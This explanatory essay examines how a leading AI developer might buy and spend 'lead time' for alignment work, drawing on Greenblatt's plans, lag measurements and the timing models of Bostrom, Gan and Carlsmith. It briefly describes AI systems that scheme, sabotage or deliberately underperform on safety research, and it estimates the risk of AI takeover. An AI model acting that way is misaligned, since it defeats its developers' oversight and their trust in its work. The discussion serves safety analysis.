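# Buying lead time for AI safety work: strategies and their tradeoffs

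## What lead time is and why safety work needs it

In writing about AI safety, lead time is how long the most advanced AI developer could stop advancing before a less careful rival caught up. Researchers use the term when they ask what a company or country should do once it has AI systems that can do most of the work people now do at a computer. Such systems could also do AI research, and so help build successors that exceed human ability. Nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that those successors would do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. A developer with a lead can delay building them and work on alignment without a rival building them first.

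The threshold in this debate is transformative AI. In a 2024 checklist of goals for AI developers, Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety group at the AI company Anthropic, defined it as AI that could stand in for a person in every job that people can do remotely, including AI research. He thought it plausible that substantially superhuman systems would follow within a few months or years. Lead time matters because this interval could be short. A six-month lead would be half the available time if the interval were one year, but would make little difference to safety if it were thirty.

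### A lead of six months

Suppose a careful firm is six months ahead of a careless one, so the careless firm will be able to build in six months whatever the careful firm can build today. The careful firm now has transformative AI and suspects that its next system will be dangerous. It can stop making its AI more capable and use its staff, chips and AI systems for safety work instead. Many researchers call this "burning" the lead. After four months, the firm has two months of lead left. After six, the careless firm has caught up, and the careful firm's restraint no longer prevents dangerous AI from being built.

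The length of the lead depends on the rival's progress, so the careful firm can lose it without making a mistake in its own research. If the careless firm steals a copy of the leading model, a six-month lead may shrink to almost nothing overnight.

Lead time differs from long timelines, the expectation that transformative AI is still many years away for everyone. If timelines are long, researchers have years to prepare, but no developer is necessarily ahead of the others. Two firms that reach transformative AI in the same week of 2045 would have had plenty of time to prepare, but neither would have a lead. Lead time also lets a developer test the transformative systems it already has and put them to work, whereas researchers preparing before such systems exist have to guess how they will behave.

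A careful firm can pause without losing its lead if its careless rival agrees to stop too and the careful firm can check that it has. A firm six months ahead in January would still be six months ahead in December. The pause can last as long as the agreement holds, so a firm with a lead of months can delay for years. The longest delays that researchers discuss all depend on such an agreement.

### Why AI labour does not remove the need for time

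AI systems might make a long lead unnecessary by speeding up safety research. If they made safety researchers ten times as productive, a six-month lead would allow as much research as five years at the old pace, and perhaps a few weeks would be enough.

But the same AI labour also speeds up everything else. The careless firm will soon have it too, and any firm that keeps developing AI will produce stronger systems faster. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that automated research could leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react to them.

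Safety research may also gain less from AI labour than other AI research does. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two AI safety researchers, explain why in a July 2026 alignment roadmap written for a responsible company in the lead. Training works best where someone can score the result, which is easy for a program's speed but hard for an argument that a future system will stay honest. The roadmap estimates that safety research would speed up about threefold on average while AI raises the productivity of AI research staff from three to fifteen times its former level. One of the calculations behind the estimate raises the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6, so a fifteenfold speed-up in AI research corresponds to roughly a fivefold one in safety. These figures are guesses. Greenblatt and Larsen also note that safety research probably depends more on labour, and less on computing power,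 than capabilities research does, so extra labour may help it more.

Safety research done by AI systems may also be unreliable, because the systems themselves may be misaligned. A system that schemes, meaning it hides its aims from its developers, could sabotage the work or deliberately do it badly. Even a system that isn't scheming may have learned in training to write what reviewers approve of, which in a young field can be far from the truth. People therefore have to check the research, and faster AI does not make them faster at checking. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the limit on progress, because a more capable AI would not produce more usable research if its developers had to hold it back until they understood its earlier work.

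Much of the work also has to happen in sequence. Researchers build a test, look for failures, change how they train the system and then test again. They also need to set some tests aside to check whether the improvement is real. More AI workers can run more of these cycles in parallel, but each new cycle in a sequence depends on what was learned from the previous one. Greenblatt and Larsen write that their own plan could fail if researchers can't repeat the cycle fast enough to finish in time.

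The value of a lead depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, a developer hardly needs a lead. If it would take fifty years, six months will not help, except perhaps to show that the problem is that hard. The case for using a lead for safety work is strongest in between, where a modest amount of extra time decides the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, takes a similar view in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that developers will not have enough on the current course.

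### From a checklist to a plan

Bowman's checklist is a useful place to start the history of buying time, because the idea was largely missing from it. Bowman divided the future into three chapters. In the first, before transformative AI, a developer prepares, and staying close to the frontier is perhaps its top priority, subject to safety constraints. In the second, AI systems do much of the safety research. The third begins when AI is broadly superhuman. Bowman thought a developer that had not solved the main safety problems by then would probably be unable to recover from major errors. He also expected governments to be so involved by that stage that the company would have few large decisions left to make.

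In a 2024 reply, Greenblatt objected mainly that Bowman's plan set too low a standard of security against theft by states and that it lacked a clear end point. A plan to solve alignment and then leave matters to the government could easily end with the government building far stronger AI as fast as possible. Greenblatt wanted a delay, perhaps of five years or more, between transformative AI and anything wildly superhuman.

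He proposed that developers instead stop at AI systems about as able as the best human experts, and trustworthy enough that people could rely on their judgement even where nobody could check it. These systems would then take over the work, a step now usually called handoff, and would have more than three years before anyone had to build something much smarter to keep up. They could spend those years aligning their successors, or could advise a longer delay.

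No company had a lead that long, so Greenblatt proposed using "vast amounts of AI labor" to gain the time. AI systems could help produce demonstrations of risk, and of capabilities that would worry national security officials, so that governments became willing to give up more for a delay. They could also reduce how much governments had to give up, for instance by improving satellite tracking of data centres and methods for states to check each other's compliance, or by building up rewards for countries that cooperate.

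When another commenter asked how he would align even these expert-level systems, Greenblatt said that he had no amazing proposals. His plan was mostly to have AI do a huge amount of research, along with some long shots. He acknowledged this weakness but said that most realistic plans have one at least as large. Extra time gives developers a chance to find an alignment method, but they may still not find one.

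### Plans A to E

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do about the risk. Futures with less political will have less lead time. A fifth case, Plan E, covers a world in which almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Political will | Lead time | Use of the time |
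|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety work while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | The US government acts to secure a lead | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company is willing to spend its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly rough handoff |
| D | A small team inside the company cares, with little support | Little or none | Whatever safety research the team can get from limited computing power |
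| E | Almost no dedicated effort | Little or none | Attempts to raise political will |

Plan A's ten years come from an agreement that holds the competitors back, not from one competitor's lead over another. Plan C is the case of the careful firm with a six-month lead.

Greenblatt estimated the chance that AI systems take over at 7% if the world follows Plan A, about 45% if it follows Plan D and 75% if it follows Plan E. The difference between Plans A and D reflects more than ten years of delay. A world that can manage Plan A also has governments that take the danger seriously and companies that apply the safety methods they already know, and both would lower the risk even without a delay.

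The percentages are one researcher's tentative judgement, though Greenblatt is well informed. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research and came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress. But such contests test predictions that can be checked within a year, and we have no past outcomes against which to score a forecast of AI takeover.

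By July 2026 Greenblatt had raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A from 7% to about 19%, while his estimate for Plan D was still about 45%. Going from Plan D to Plan A would now remove 58% of the risk, down from 84% on his earlier figures. The 7% estimate now seems to require a nearly ideal version of Plan A. The claim that Plan A is less risky is more credible than the size of the estimated reduction, since it rests on the simple argument that developers who have more time and take more care should make fewer fatal mistakes.

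In 2025 Greenblatt concluded that people worried about misalignment should work mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. That advice makes sense if political will is roughly fixed. But if AI labour or ordinary advocacy can raise it, working to move the world to a better plan may do more good than working to carry out a poor one well.

### The roadmap and its three routes

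The plans reached a wider public on 9 July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by forecasters including Greenblatt, Larsen and Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced it as a call to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence, which could otherwise arrive around 2030. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but does not predict it. According to a column by the company Timewell, the forecasters give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening and consider Plan D the most likely, at 25 to 50%. The definitions of the plans have changed slightly since 2025. Plan B now centres on sabotaging China's AI development, and a new Plan S stands for an indefinite halt.

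Greenblatt and Larsen published their alignment roadmap as a supplement to the scenario and labelled it a very rough draft. It deals mainly with Plan C, in which a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months and its leaders would accept a slowdown of several months but would also take large risks to stay ahead. They advise the company to spend most of its lead before handoff and save the rest so that the AI systems it hands off to don't have to rush either. Even so, they write that misaligned AI takeover is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. This is more pessimistic than one would expect from Greenblatt's 45% for Plan D, which is supposed to be worse, and is another reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

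If a few months are probably too few, a company in this position has good reason to look for more. Greenblatt and Larsen make buying time a priority for the company's AI labour, and describe three routes:

- **Raising willingness to pay.** Willingness to pay is what a government would give up for lead time, whether in money, growth, secrecy or advantage over other states. AI systems could help to show officials what the technology can do and how it can go wrong.
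- **Lowering the price.** The price of lead time is everything a government must give up or risk to gain a given delay. If inspectors could confirm that a rival had stopped training large models without seeing its military secrets, an agreement to stop would cost both sides less.
- **Gaining time directly.** Here AI labour goes into holding rivals back or keeping the lead from leaking away. Greenblatt and Larsen mention help with non-proliferation, meaning efforts to keep dangerous models, chips and methods from spreading, as well as cyber operations and weapons research.

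Some work serves more than one strategy for buying lead time. For example, a better way to find hidden data centres would make it easier for two governments to trust an agreement and would also give either of them a list of targets.

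## How long the lead is and what shortens it

A developer that plans to use a six-month lead for safety work has to know that it has one. Nobody can observe lead time directly, because it depends on how fast the rival moves after the leader stops. Researchers instead estimate how long ago the leader could do what the rival can do today. By that method, as of December 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The leading American companies are so close together that the lead switches between them.

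A rival's lag, measured by how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level, equals the leader's lead time only if the rival progresses as fast as the leader did. If a rival three months behind moves at half the leader's old speed, the leader can stop for six months before the rival catches up. If the rival moves at twice the leader's old speed, perhaps because it can copy known methods, the leader has six weeks.

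### Months behind on benchmarks

The usual way to measure a lag is to compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the day a model's weights became public and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because the count rises by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

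Averages depend less on the choice of day. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In May 2026 it found that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. On the same scale, it found that Chinese models had been four to 14 months behind American ones since 2023, with an average gap of seven months, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so the present gap between the two countries' public models is probably well below that average.

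Companies release models every few weeks or months, so outsiders see progress in jumps, and the estimated lag depends on how one handles those jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options: compare the release date of the lagging model with that of the nearest frontier model above its score, compare it with that of the nearest one below, or fit smooth lines to both groups and compare the lines. Raschka uses the first method, which tends to give a short lag because the frontier model that first passes a given score may pass it by a wide margin. The choice of method can change the estimate considerably, as Epoch AI's own numbers show. The four-month gap was also a gap of 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace 8 points take almost seven months, so four months is too low unless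 the frontier sped up in early 2026.

The measured lead also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so private tests better measure how a model handles new problems, and the lead may be longer in practice than public tests suggest.

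A single release can also halve a lead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest open-weight lag on record at 9.8 months, in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. DeepSeek released its next model, R1, in January, and Raschka, using a different index, puts it only 130 days behind. A closed developer that began a six-month pause that December because it believed it had a lead of nearly ten months would have learned within weeks that its lead was only about four months.

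There is often no measurable gap between the leading American companies. Willison reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the same score, 53, to Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 55, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. By early December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the firm's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from one version to the next, so the two gaps may not be comparable. Even so, the American lead would have looked nearly gone in late October and healthy six weeks later.

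### Unreleased models

All these comparisons use models that the public can try. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, and a leading company deciding whether to pause has to compare its best one with its rival's.

Outsiders rarely see such models, because figures that show the size of a lead can also help rivals close it. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, did publish one set of figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent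 enough to justify it.

One rough estimate comes from a chart that Anthropic left unredacted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) notes that two unreleased Anthropic models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public models of the same date. That is about three weeks of progress at the company's recent pace. Two data points from one company are too few to establish how much other companies hold back. A leader knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at its rival's, so it could start a pause believing it has a three-month lead when it has only one month.

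### Computing power and the catch-up calculation

A gap in computing power is a better guide to what a rival can do next than a gap in test scores. Developers need computing power to train models, run experiments, and run the AI systems that do research for them. A company can match a leader's test scores and still have far fewer AI workers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its capacity.

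However, computing power is a poor guide to how good a model is. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 7.6 times as much computing power to train as GPT-5, though the figures for both models are speculative. Grok 4 still scored lower. Better methods can make up for fewer chips, and methods keep improving, so a leader that stops can expect even a rival with few chips to catch up eventually.

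Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, estimates how long that would take in a 2026 essay on capability restraint, meaning efforts to slow, stop or steer AI development for the sake of safety. He starts from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. A rival with half of a paused leader's computing power therefore catches up after eight months, and one with a quarter after sixteen. In general:

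months to catch up = halving time × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ rival's computing power)

A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. One with a hundredth needs 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months.

The eight-month figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months, and they made the estimate before AI systems did much AI research. METR has since concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured overall capability, which also improves with extra computing power, so its finding does not give a new halving time. The first row of the table shows the result if methods were also improving twice as fast as in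 the 2024 estimate.

| Halving time | Rival has half | Rival has a tenth | Rival has a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (twice the 2024 pace) | 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 5 months (fast end of the 2024 range) | 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months (central 2024 estimate) | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months (slow end of the 2024 range) | 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

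The calculation assumes that the rival starts with methods as good as the leader's, improves them as fast as the whole field used to, and never adds computing power. The lead is roughly six months longer if the rival's methods start six months behind, and shorter if the rival buys more chips.

One case suggests that followers can catch up much faster than the formula predicts. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, which by the formula would put it 28 months behind. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, which is less than the uncertainty in either score. The estimate of GPT-5's computing power may be wrong, but it would have to be very wrong to explain the whole discrepancy. Moonshot could also learn from what others had published, and Chinese developers are accused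 of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and other leaders kept releasing new models during those months, and a leader that paused and shared less would be harder to follow.

A rival could also take longer than the table shows. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause if fewer people work on them and less computing power is available for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many improvements appear only when developers train at a larger scale than before, in which case a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would find few of them. But Davidson also notes that AI labour has already about doubled the pace of research without running into a shortage of computing power, so such a shortage may not limit progress soon. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries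 that controlled computing power could probably prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that doing so for decades would be much harder.

A leader can also shorten its lead by continuing to improve its methods while holding back from using them. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that the unused improvements accumulate and that rivals can get them through theft or leaks. A rival with too few chips to find the improvements itself would then get them all at once.

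### Faster progress, same number of months

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and doubles its pace, and the rival follows the same path and doubles its own pace four months later. The rival still reaches every level of ability four months after the leader. But the gap in ability between their best models is now twice as large, because both make twice as much progress each month.

Something like this has already happened. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A four-month lead now amounts to a gap of nearly 5 points, up from 2 at the old rate. The leader's model may be far more useful for research or war than its rival's, but the leader has only as much time for a pause as before.

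The most dramatic sign of acceleration is in the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, which Pachocki published in November 2026. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in eight months of 2026 than in the previous three years.

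This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved a great deal by other means (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Broader capability indices show no break in 2026 to match the one in loss. To explain the gap, METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

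The acceleration may also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slope is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten.

We can infer little about OpenAI's lead from the figures, because differences in training data and in how models split text into pieces make loss hard to compare between companies. Whether a lead is growing in months depends on why the leader sped up and whether its rivals can do the same. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report on Anthropic as evidence that AI labour has already doubled the company's pace. If so, the company with the best AI should gain most from using it, and its lead could grow in months as well as in ability for as long as it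 keeps going.

The commenter nostalgebraist argues instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI and Anthropic made the same one-off improvement at different times. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and it took the lead. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and it overtook OpenAI. On this reading, OpenAI lost its lead without slowing down, and a leader that had paused would have lost it sooner.

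### Whether a lead lasts

Law professor Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country cannot secure a lasting lead by dropping safety rules, because AI is software and spreads too quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a government that gives up safety for speed loses its advantage within months, while the loss of safety lasts.

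The gap had still not closed in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put it at 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). A percentage is also a poor measure of time, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. On Epoch AI's scale, the American lead never fell below four months. American developers have therefore stayed ahead for years, although China has matched each of their advances within months.

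They stayed ahead by continuing to advance, which a developer stops doing when it pauses to use its lead for safety work. The evidence supports Abiri on this point. If a company cuts corners now to gain two months for safety work once its systems become dangerous, rivals may copy its advance long before then. But a lead can be useful for safety work without being permanent, as long as it exists when the leader needs to stop and lasts until the work is done.

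Abiri's argument is also stronger for methods than for computing power. A rival can learn a training method from a paper or a departing employee, but a chip factory is harder to copy. Carlsmith notes that the most advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies with extremely expensive equipment. A lead in methods may last only months, while a large lead in computing power could last for years if governments keep the rival from buying or building more.

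## What a month of lead time is worth, and when to spend it

A developer can spend a six-month lead only once, so it has to choose when. If it pauses development late, its AI systems can do more of the safety research, and its researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear. But if it waits too long, it may already have built something dangerous.

### How much research fits into six months

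A pause can yield more safety work if it comes later, when AI speeds up research more. Greenblatt and Larsen roughly estimate the speed-up in safety research by raising the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6. By this rule, when AI makes AI researchers three times as productive, safety researchers become 1.9 times as productive, and a six-month pause yields as much work as about 12 months of unaided human labour. Once AI systems outdo the best human programmers, AI researchers become 15 times as productive and safety researchers 5.1 times, so the same pause yields about 30 months' worth.

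The rule covers only labour. Research also needs computing power, and adding more computing power brings diminishing returns. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that stops capabilities research and gives the freed chips to its safety researchers. They then have eleven times as much computing power but learn only 2.2 times as fast, a ratio Gan assumed rather than measured.

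The rule also leaves out judgement. A thousand AI workers achieve little if they all work on the wrong problem, and AI systems are weak at choosing the right one.

AI also can't speed up some steps. Suppose a fifth of the work, such as human review, stays at its old pace while AI makes the rest 5.1 times faster. The overall speed-up is then only 2.8 times, and six months yield about 17 months of work instead of 30. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise the overall speed-up above five times.

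### Studying the real system

A second advantage of a late pause is that once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can test the real system instead of guessing how it will behave. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects a burst of progress at that point, which he calls a "safety windfall", and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

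He illustrates this with assumed rates of progress. The table applies one set of these rates to a case in which AGI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer launched it the day it became available. Each yearly rate is a share of the remaining risk.

| Stage | Length | Assumed fall in risk per year | Risk at the end | Average fall per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% | 4.2 points |
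| Fast progress with AI help | 1 year | 25% | 26% | 0.7 points |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% | 0.1 points |
| Fundamental research | No limit | 2% | n/a | 0.03 points |

Bostrom assumes progress of 5 or 10% a year before AGI exists. At 5%, a month of work would cut a 50% risk by 0.2 percentage points. A month in the first burst is therefore worth about twenty times as much as a month before it, while a month two years later is worth half as much. If these rates are roughly right, a company that spends its lead a year too early gives up its most productive months.

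An early pause can also make a later one harder to get. Bostrom worries that people would see no benefit from the first one, conclude that pausing is pointless, and refuse to pause again when it would help.

### Why earlier months might be worth more

Bostrom's calculation puts all the danger at the launch, so a developer can safely wait until the last moment to prepare. In Gan's model, danger builds up along the way, both from each additional month of running the current system and from each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and what researchers learn early protects every later system too.

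Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later with AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, it carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Progress accelerates so sharply that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Under these assumptions, the value of pausing for a month is:

(share of later danger that a month's research removes × danger still ahead) − danger from running the current system for that month

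A month of lead time is worth the most at the start, and its value then falls. At the company's usual level of safety research, the value turns negative just before month 16, when the current system is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed chips going to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. A six-month pause would cut it to about 37%, so the first six months reduce the risk more than the next six. The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these terms. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, and the risk without a pause were still 75%, a six-month pause would only cut it to about 55%.

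In the model, waiting to pause makes a noticeable difference only if both safety research becomes more productive as AI improves and much of what researchers learn from early systems doesn't apply to later ones. Gan tests a case in which productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost. In that case, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month nine, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

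Both conditions are plausible. Greenblatt and Larsen's rule implies that safety research becomes 2.6 times as productive between their two points, which is close to Gan's tripling. But even then, the best time to pause is far from the end. By month nine, AI has covered less than a fifth of the scenario's range of ability. Most of Gan's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the exact month means little. The model still shows that delaying the pause helps only up to a point, because the pause has to come before the steps that cause most of the danger.

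### Where to stop by default

Greenblatt and Larsen's default is to pause at the lowest capability level at which handoff could work. AI systems at this level are capable enough to take over AI and safety research from people, perhaps after some narrow improvements. They don't have to be trustworthy enough yet, because the pause is meant to make them so.

The case for going this far is that AI labour and the systems available for study both keep improving until then. Larsen's 80% range for the AI research speed-up at this level is five to 100 times. By the 0.6 rule, six months would yield between 16 months and eight years of unaided labour.

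The case for stopping at this level is that the systems can already do all the work that handoff requires. Stronger ones would be harder to control, and people would still have to understand their research before relying on it. The default therefore assumes that the risk stays low until a company reaches this level and rises steeply beyond it. If Gan is right that danger builds up along the way, the company needs to do a lot of safety work before it gets there.

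Greenblatt and Larsen would sometimes pause earlier, since a company might find that it can't keep control of its systems even at lower capability levels. But an early pause uses up time the company wants for preparing handoff, so Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some extra risk early on to save that time. A company with an unusually long lead doesn't face this tradeoff, because it can pause early and still have months left later.

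Slowing down early can use up very little of American AI companies' lead over China when their security is poor. If China's progress depends mainly on models and methods stolen from those companies, a slowdown leaves less to steal, so China slows down too. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that American companies could then match the pace at which China would advance by default. They might never stop completely, but they would have more time at each level of capability than if they had raced ahead. This works only if the companies coordinate, since otherwise one could overtake the rest.

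A company might also have reasons to build stronger AI before handing off. It might have a reliable way to prevent scheming in stronger systems, or find that its research is limited by its AI's ability rather than by how fast people can understand the results. It might need a particular capability for another plan, such as sabotaging a rival's project or enhancing human intelligence. In Plan D, a small safety team may be unable to stop the company and may have to wait for stronger AI before it can finish even basic preparations.

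Signs of scheming are a reason to extend the pause, and a rival catching up faster than expected is a reason to cut it short. A developer that commits to a fixed number of months gives up the flexibility to respond to either. Bostrom modelled a similar choice by adding safety tests to his calculation, so that a developer could launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. In one scenario, the tests doubled the average wait, from 1.5 years to 3, and lowered the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shortened the wait by two years and raised the risk slightly.

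Carlsmith doubts that one long pause is the right picture. He would rather have developers meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, with the standard depending partly on how close less careful projects are. A company with a six-month lead could do this, but every month it spent at one level would leave one less month for the next. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that in practice companies will pass the relevant levels without deliberately stopping.

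### The case against a long delay

Delay has a downside even if no rival is close, because people keep dying of causes that safe superintelligence might prevent. Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so the average person would live another 1,400 years. On these assumptions, an immediate launch raises life expectancy even if it has a 97% chance of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

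That calculation compares launching now with never launching. A developer with a lead has to decide whether to wait a little longer. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile for roughly as long as:

yearly fall in AI risk > yearly death rate × chance that a launch would succeed

Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year's work lowers the risk by 2 points, to 18%. Bostrom uses a death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. If a launch has an 80% chance of success, the loss from a year's delay is 2.5% × 80%, which is also 2 points. Waiting is barely worthwhile, and the optimal delay for this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year's work lowers it by 5 points, and the optimal delay is 9.4 years.

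Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years that the average person has left, but most people alive today are unlikely to die in the next few years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, while a rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million. Carlsmith's rate of 0.75% is therefore better for a short delay, but it becomes too low for a delay of decades, because people now alive will be older by then.

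He also objects that the analysis leaves out future generations. Civilisation faces other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and safe superintelligence might reduce those too. Carlsmith puts the risk from these threats at about 0.1% a year. If the aim is for civilisation to survive, this figure replaces the death rate in the calculation.

The table applies all three rates to the same example, a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. The first row is Bostrom's result, and the other two use Carlsmith's rates in the same model.

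| What delay puts at risk | Yearly background risk | Optimal delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| People now alive (Carlsmith) | 0.75% | 11 years | 6% |
| Civilisation (Carlsmith) | 0.1% | 29 years | 1% |

The longer delays assume that safety research keeps up the same pace for decades, which is unlikely. Carlsmith estimates that delay is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks researchers could easily manage that for several years, though maybe not for decades.

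Bostrom's assumed stages of progress support this. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls by an average of 1.2 percentage points a year during the five-year stage of slower progress, which is above the top of Carlsmith's range. After that, it falls by about 0.4 points a year. At that pace, further delay could still be worthwhile for future generations but would no longer benefit people now alive.

The background risk could also change during a delay. Carlsmith thinks AI might make biological attacks easier before defences catch up, which would make waiting riskier, though better medicine would make it less risky. He also criticises supporters of a pause who would lift it only after a formal proof of safety, because the last small reductions in AI risk may take so long that other dangers outweigh them.

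Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration whatever its caveats. Bostrom favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing once it is available, but he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Binder had earlier considered the interests of humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

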